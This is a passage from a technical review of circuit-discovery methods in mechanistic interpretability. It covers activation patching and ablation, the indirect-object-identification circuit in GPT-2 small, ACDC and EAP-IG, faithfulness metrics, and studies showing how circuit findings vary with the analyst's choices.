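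In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with activation patching, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying when they looked inside them. They used mean ablation instead, with averages taken over the training text, so that a removed component could no longer supply the name. Mean ablation can push the model into unusual states, but they argue that this should usually make a circuit look worse than it is, which is the safer error.

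On IOI, the corrupted sentence determines what a patch can detect. These versions are adapted from a longer list by Heimersheim and Nanda, with "Mary and John … John" as the clean sentence:

| Corrupted sentence | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name, and its position among the first two names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |

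Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much the choice of corrupted sentences matters in GPT-2 small. They ranked all 144 heads by the damage from corrupting each one. One of the four induction heads, which help the model register the repeated name, came second when the corrupted sentences had three unrelated names. All four dropped out of the top 26 when the corrupted sentences only exchanged the two names, because a name still occurs twice in those sentences and patching these heads therefore changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes to the input for finding what a component tracks, and wide ones for confirming a whole circuit.

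### Effects that do not add up

The two logic gates also show why adding up the effects of patching each member of a group doesn't predict the effect of patching the whole group. With the AND gate, corrupting either A or B removes the whole output, and corrupting both has the same effect. With the OR gate, corrupting either one alone has no effect, but corrupting both removes the whole output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the gap between restoring a component and corrupting it. Let $Y_{\text{clean}}$ and $Y_{\text{corr}}$ be the scores of the two untouched runs. Let $Y_{\text{restored}}$ be the score of the corrupted run with the component restored, and $Y_{\text{damaged}}$ the score of the clean run with the component corrupted. Then

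$$\underbrace{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{damaged}}}_{\text{effect of corrupting}} = \underbrace{Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{corr}}}_{\text{effect of restoring}} + I$$

$$I = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{damaged}} - Y_{\text{restored}} + Y_{\text{corr}}$$

The interaction $I$ measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for input A of the AND gate and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for input A of the OR gate.

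They measured these quantities on 1,000 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, had the largest restoring effect of any head, at 2.575. Corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so its interaction was −2.281 and it ranked 12th by damage. Nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass that information on behaved more like inputs to an AND gate. Restoring them had almost no effect, because the rest of the corrupted run contained no repeated name for the model to act on. Corrupting them did enough damage to rank all nine in the top 26.

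A head's interaction doesn't show which other components it interacts with. Four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, but for three of them, corrupting the name movers changed the head's own effect by at most 0.02. The negative interactions of those three don't seem to come from standing in for the name movers.

The effect of corrupting a group of heads can even reverse depending on which other heads are corrupted. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit corrupted, those 118 heads shifted the output towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08. Measuring single heads in the clean run could not have revealed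 this reversal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero. Restoring and corrupting should therefore give similar results when the two prompts are nearly alike. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between restoring and corrupting was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where one word changes between singular and plural. It was 0.919 on IOI with the two names exchanged and 0.509 with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

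The sentence pairs that give the most consistent rankings also hide the induction heads, so researchers have to choose between consistent rankings and finding those heads. A method can also look better on artificial networks than on trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 transformers that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods, each built from a program by a compiler called Tracr, and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them.

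Patching and ablation can disagree even when the components' contributions are additive. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which every component adds an amount to a total and the sign of the total decides the answer. Patching a component changes the total by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it removes its contribution on the current input. The size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

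For example, suppose two components each contribute −1 on the current input and +2 on the other. The current total is −2. Removing either component leaves −1, so the decision stays the same. Replacing either one's contribution with +2 gives a total of +1, which flips the decision. A researcher who counted flipped answers would conclude from the patches that each component controls the decision, and from the ablations that neither matters, even though the example involves no backup or repair. Khemais proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are in trained language models.

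### States the model never reaches

Copying a real activation should disturb a model less than inserting zeros or an average. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this argument from earlier researchers, though it says it prefers real activations because more projects had used them. But a real activation can still cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, because it may not fit the run that receives it. In a patched IOI run, one head's output may come from a sentence that repeats John's name while the other heads' outputs come from a sentence that repeats Mary's, a combination no ordinary sentence would produce.

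The risk is greater when researchers construct the replacement activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods. One shifts activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features. The third is distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. The paper compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The model may still give the expected answers after such a patch, so accurate behaviour doesn't prove that its internal state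 is normal.

An unusual state does no harm if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. Nadaf's software flags patched activations far outside the normal spread, then labels them harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. The pernicious label is a useful warning, but patching a component that matters should also have a large effect, so further experiments are needed to establish which of these results are wrong.

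### Patching a direction inside a component

Subspace patching swaps a component's activation along one or a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers use it when they suspect that only those directions carry the information of interest. It is more precise than patching the whole activation, but the swap can affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

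Consider an example network with three units, where input $x$ produces activations $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so $y = x$. The first unit varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

Now patch the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units, using the activations from another input $x'$:

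$$h_{\text{patched}} = h(x) + v\,\big(v \cdot h(x') - v \cdot h(x)\big) = \left(x + \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

The output becomes $(x' - x) + x = x'$, as it would if $v$ carried the input. With $x = 1$ and $x' = -1$, the activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1) and the output goes from 1 to −1. The patch has used variation in the unused first unit to change the idle second one. Copying both units in full gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component can expose the problem.

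*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Khemais notes that it passes the usual checks for sufficiency and necessity. The danger seems greatest when a researcher uses an optimiser to find the direction that changes the output most, because that objective doesn't penalise the use of idle pathways.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice were artefacts of how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. On this view, an explanation should not be rejected just because a patch works partly through a normally idle pathway.

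## Assembling a circuit and scoring it

A patch measures one component or connection at a time. To assemble a circuit from such measurements, researchers usually start at the output and find the components that affect the answer directly. Then they look for whatever affects those components, and continue back towards the input. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for IOI in GPT-2 small. Later researchers have used their 26-head circuit to test automated methods and ways of scoring circuits, so this section describes it in some detail.

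### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the answer

An attention head computes a query at each token and compares it with the keys of that token and every earlier one. Tokens whose keys match the query better get more attention, and the head outputs an average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention. A patch can therefore change a head's output through its queries, keys or values.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, with replacement activations taken from sentences with three unrelated names. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0) greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, 59% of the attention from these three name movers went to "Mary".

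To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the weights that determine what a head writes, and converted the result to logits. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Their role is one of the better supported ones because this check uses the heads' weights and doesn't rely on ablation.

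The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so something must direct them to "Mary". Wang and colleagues patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. When they patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure from those four heads led back to the early layers.

| Class and heads | Proposed role | Intervention that picked them out |
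|---|---|---|
| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction | Patching their direct route to the logits lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit | The same patch raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) | Patching their route into the name movers' queries |
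| Duplicate token heads: 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", signal where the first one was | Patching their route into the S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction heads: 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Supply the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" | Patching their route into the S-inhibition heads' values (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
| Previous token heads: 2.2, 4.11 | Record at that token that "John" came just before it | Patching their route into the induction heads' keys |
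| Backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are off | Patching their direct route to the logits after ablating the name movers |

Finding that the S-inhibition heads matter doesn't establish what they tell the name movers. They could pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by copying the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit differences were:

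| Name in the copied signal | Position correct | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They summarise the table with

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. "Discard the name that occurs twice" is a fair description of the result, but the model mostly gets there by directing attention away from a place in the sentence.

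Another patch traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with the names in different positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much.

The evidence for other parts of the circuit is weaker. Wang and colleagues list checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run, and they call their selection of exactly eight backup heads arbitrary. They also left every MLP layer in place. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads account for the behaviour only together with MLP layers that nobody had explained.

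If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This supports the duplicate-detection part of the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of the example without the circuit.

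### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a set of heads $C$, Wang and colleagues ablate every other head in the model $M$, using means over the three-name sentences, and measure the average logit difference $F(C)$. Faithfulness is the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56. People usually quote this as 87% faithfulness.

A small gap is easy to get. Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the gap of the full 26-head circuit. Leaving out negative name movers raises the logit difference and leaving out backups lowers it, so these errors can cancel.

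Completeness is meant to catch what faithfulness misses. The circuit and the model should stay alike when a researcher removes any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which gives a logit difference of 3.0. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that whole route, removing $K$ reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the model still gets 3.0 from the other route, so the incompleteness score is 3.0.

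Testing every subset of a circuit is impractical when the circuit is large. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each requires averaging over many sentences for both the circuit and the model. At one second per subset, the test would take about two years for 26 heads and nearly 35,000 years for 40.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of subsets. Ten random subsets and each whole class of heads gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score large, and reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, so the failure doesn't point to any obvious missing part. The naive circuit did about as badly on the greedy test, but much worse than the full circuit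 on the random subsets and whole classes. That second result is the main evidence that the additional 13 heads improve the account.

Minimality asks whether each head $v$ is needed. It requires that for every $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Setting $K$ aside first prevents redundancy from hiding a useful head. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, for instance, the circuit scores 1.01, and removing head 8.10 as well leaves 0.24. That change is 22% of the full model's logit difference.

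This test is lenient because the researcher needs only one favourable $K$ per head. Two backup heads pass with a change of about 1%, from 0.45 to 0.41. Name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers *raised* the logit difference, from 1.91 to 2.11, because the formula uses only the size of the change.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable even for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, and that some remain intractable when an approximate answer would do. These proofs concern the worst case, so a cleverer algorithm may still work on the networks that people train without searching through all the subsets, but researchers can't assume that it found the best circuit.

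### Automated methods

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers turned the backwards search into an algorithm called ACDC. It works on edges, the connections between components:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and visit the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
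3. Delete the edge for good if
$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$
and otherwise keep it. Then go on to the next edge.

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's, and is zero when they agree. ACDC searches for a circuit with few edges and low divergence, and the threshold $\tau$ sets how much added divergence it accepts for removing an edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already found.

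ACDC never restores a deleted edge, which matters when two edges are redundant. Deleting the first leaves the behaviour intact, so ACDC removes it. Deleting the second would then destroy the behaviour, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and visiting the edges in the opposite order would give a different one. The researchers found that the order changed the result in one of their experiments.

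When ACDC used logit difference instead of KL divergence on IOI, it missed the negative name movers altogether, because removing them improves the logit difference. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Results also depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a cheaper method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Ordinary attribution patching can miss an important edge if the gradient happens to be flat at the clean prompt. EAP-IG averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

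$$(z_u' - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s clean and corrupted outputs, $z$ and $z'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. In the earlier example of a score $0.5a + a^2$, attribution patching gave 0.5 where the true effect was 1.5. If $a$ moves in step with the blend, averaging over five blends gives 1.3.

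EAP-IG estimates how much corrupting each edge on its own would change the loss. The researcher then assembles high-scoring edges into a circuit of a chosen size, rather than optimising the circuit directly. Hanna and colleagues rescaled faithfulness so that 1 means the full model's clean score and 0 its corrupted score. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits from ordinary attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, removing dead ends left nothing in the circuit. EAP-IG did much better because it gave a high score to the crucial edge from the input into the first MLP layer.

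On IOI, however, when edges were scored by logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Another approach is to learn which parts to keep. In Subnetwork Probing, as the ACDC researchers adapted it, every component has a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that blends its clean activation with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise, in simplified form,

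$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

and then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The first term rewards agreement with the model and the second penalises size, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The same idea works with a mask for each edge. Because all the masks change together, the method can take account of how parts combine, which scoring them one at a time can't do.

This flexibility seems to make Subnetwork Probing more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a control that runs the search methods on reset networks, which lack the trained ability. All methods did better on the trained network, but Subnetwork Probing also had some success on the reset one, especially when it replaced activations with zeros.

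### What a score should be compared with

On its own, 87% faithfulness is hard to interpret. Perhaps most large subsets of the model would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied reference points by turning the usual criteria into statistical tests. They applied three strict tests to six circuits from earlier work:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. The test allows a probability within 0.1 of one half.
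- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random. They add a random path to the circuit, delete one of its new edges and record the change, then repeat this thousands of times to learn what an unnecessary edge looks like.

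| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: proportion of x's in a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Researchers had written the two compiled circuits into their networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. None of the four circuits that researchers discovered in trained networks passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small failed all three.

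Failing these tests doesn't always mean a circuit is bad. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. A bad circuit can also pass if a test has little statistical power, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't rule out the ideal. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens with their equivalence and independence tests.

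The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had concluded that every head in the IOI circuit contributed, but they tested whole heads rather than edges and chose a favourable $K$ for each head.

Shi and colleagues also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. This is much stronger evidence than the 87% figure alone, because it shows that the choice of edges matters a great deal. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% of the size of their models.

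The knockout results were less consistent. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the network. But for IOI and greater-than, corrupting the circuit's edges also did more damage than corrupting the entire model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared corrupting the 26 IOI heads with corrupting all 144. The reversal disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation, and they conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

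### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit could beat every random set and still reveal little about how the model does the task. It may be an average over prompts that the model processes in different ways, or consist of parts necessary for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both possibilities in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used 1,000 examples from each of six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, copying a colour from the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

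For each example $i$, they scored all the components with EAP-IG or with a related method, relevance patching (RelP), and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

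Li and Subramani measured specificity by ablating a task's own circuit and recording the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits instead. A difference near zero means that ablating the other circuits did about as much damage on average. They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

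| Components | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but hardly specific, while the neuron circuits were specific but had very few neurons in common from one example to the next. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so using them instead didn't obviously solve the problem. A standard control would not have revealed the lack of specificity, because on most tasks ablating the circuit of heads and MLP layers did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up.

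Whole MLP layers probably explain much of this. They made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models, and removing the same large layers is likely to harm any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the start-of-text marker. The original IOI circuit contains no MLP layers, so these results don't show that its 26 heads are equally unspecific.

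Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks, counting a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuit for every example. They then ablated the components that belonged to one task of the pair but not the other. For five of the six tasks, this harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task the components belonged to, or more. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating its components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

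The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

This weakens the common inference that two tasks share an algorithm if their circuits share many components. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit recur in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. Without the comparable figure for unrelated tasks, it is hard to tell how much of that overlap reflects a shared method. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the reuse may be real and useful, because a model could apply the same general operations to many tasks.

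Running one task's circuit on another task is a more direct test than counting shared parts. Hanna and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small with two tasks, naming the country for a capital city and naming a category, such as gems for diamonds. The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A single overlap figure can't show that difference. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks.

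## How circuit results change with the analyst's choices and with the inputs

The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score was measured for one set of heads, with everything else ablated in one way. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the ablation. This was worth testing because no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had used the same procedure.

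Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but scored it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced averages with activations from a single three-name sentence. They also lowered the scores by treating all token positions alike, although the circuit assigns each head to particular positions. Even under the original procedure, the score rose with the number of sentences in the average and was higher for sentences that open with the repeated name.

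A circuit's score also depends on how the analyst averages over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 1.0, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 150%) / 2 = 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores on their circuit.

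The scores of individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, because the score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can match the model on average because its overshoots on some prompts cancel its undershoots on others.

Miller and colleagues argue that the true circuit depends partly on the ablation used to define it. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, which the model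 needs. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit while testing search methods that used values from other inputs, and the methods appeared to fail. Once the correct circuit was defined with the same ablation as the search, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

The measured overlap between two circuits can also depend on how the analyst breaks ties. Sheng and Fu compared a dense version of their proof-step transformer with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. The ten top-scoring attention heads in each version overlapped highly when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head, can pick the same heads in both models even when those heads' scores are tied with others. Overlap between groups of connections was low throughout and sometimes close to that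 of a random baseline.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

These studies change one or two choices at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven in combination. The study was preregistered and used only options from published software to analyze GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It combined seven ways of scoring edges, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random samples of prompts, for a total of 18,480 analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so 7,561 produced a result.

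A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components are involved. Mahale had a regulatory use in mind. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst would have filed a different one. The main measure is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements,

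$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of analyses that gave statement $c$ and $N$ is the total. The result was 73.2%. With the nine statements that actually occurred, the highest possible value is about 89%.

The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and many components, followed by late layers and few components at 28.5%. Two analysts following published practice could therefore disagree about whether the same behaviour depends on the early or late layers of the same model.

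Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which, judging by the counts, must be the one about early layers. Random sets of edges of that size also lead to only one statement, because they touch every component. For the largest circuits, the "early layers" statement probably reflects circuit size more than where the model does the task.

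Circuit size also affects the paper's median overlap, which is only 4% of a pair's combined edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs have those two sizes. The 4% median is still far above chance, since two random circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would have an overlap of about 0.3%.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Random circuits matched for size disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the search methods do find something about the model. (Without matching for size, the random circuits looked *more* consistent than the discovered ones, and Mahale rightly declines to read anything into that.) The averages cover very different cases, however:

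| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The advantage of discovered circuits over random ones comes from circuits with 200 edges or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits give more consistent statements than discovered ones because they spread over nearly the whole model. Below 5,000 edges, discovered circuits of the same size still disagree with each other between a third and three fifths of the time.

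Agreeing in advance on only one of the analyst's choices would not reduce disagreement much. Fixing the metric helped most, but still left 59.4% disagreement. Fixing the kind of ablation left 70.1%, even though the ablation and the corrupted prompts together explain most of the variation in circuit size. Changing the sample of prompts made almost no difference.

The study has one author and covers one model and one task, and a preregistered replication on Pythia-160m had not yet run when the paper appeared. The scoring methods all estimate effects from gradients, so the grid includes neither ACDC nor tracing by hand. The study rejected almost no analyses that used the metric for damage from removing a circuit, but it rejected between 63% and 78% of those that used each of the other three metrics. The removal metric therefore supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The exact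 73.2% depends on this mix of remaining analyses, though the disagreement among circuits of equal size is harder to dismiss.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Disagreement about edges would matter less if the different circuits were interchangeable, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that they often are. They used a copying task in which the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data, built a set of prompts from each band, and added a mixed control set. They then ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five sets in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and got 75 circuits.

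The circuits differed in structure. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model handles rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

To test this, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts and added the edges found for only one set. If the edges found only for rare words, for example, were specific to rare words, adding them should help with rare words and do little for common ones. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the set they came from and by 0.733 on the other sets. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the original set. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared for at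 least three of the five sets recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits.

Repeating the search within one band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples, but each circuit worked about as well on the other samples' prompts as on its own. Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many workable subgraphs. Small differences between prompts can determine which of several redundant routes ACDC keeps, and so can the order in which it visits edges.

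A test that never finds a difference would produce the same results, so they also built a task with two real mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told a small transformer either to copy a word from it or to answer from a table memorised in training. In six networks, ablation had already confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

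But the circuits for rare and common words are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the edges specific to one band again helped almost as much on the other bands, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

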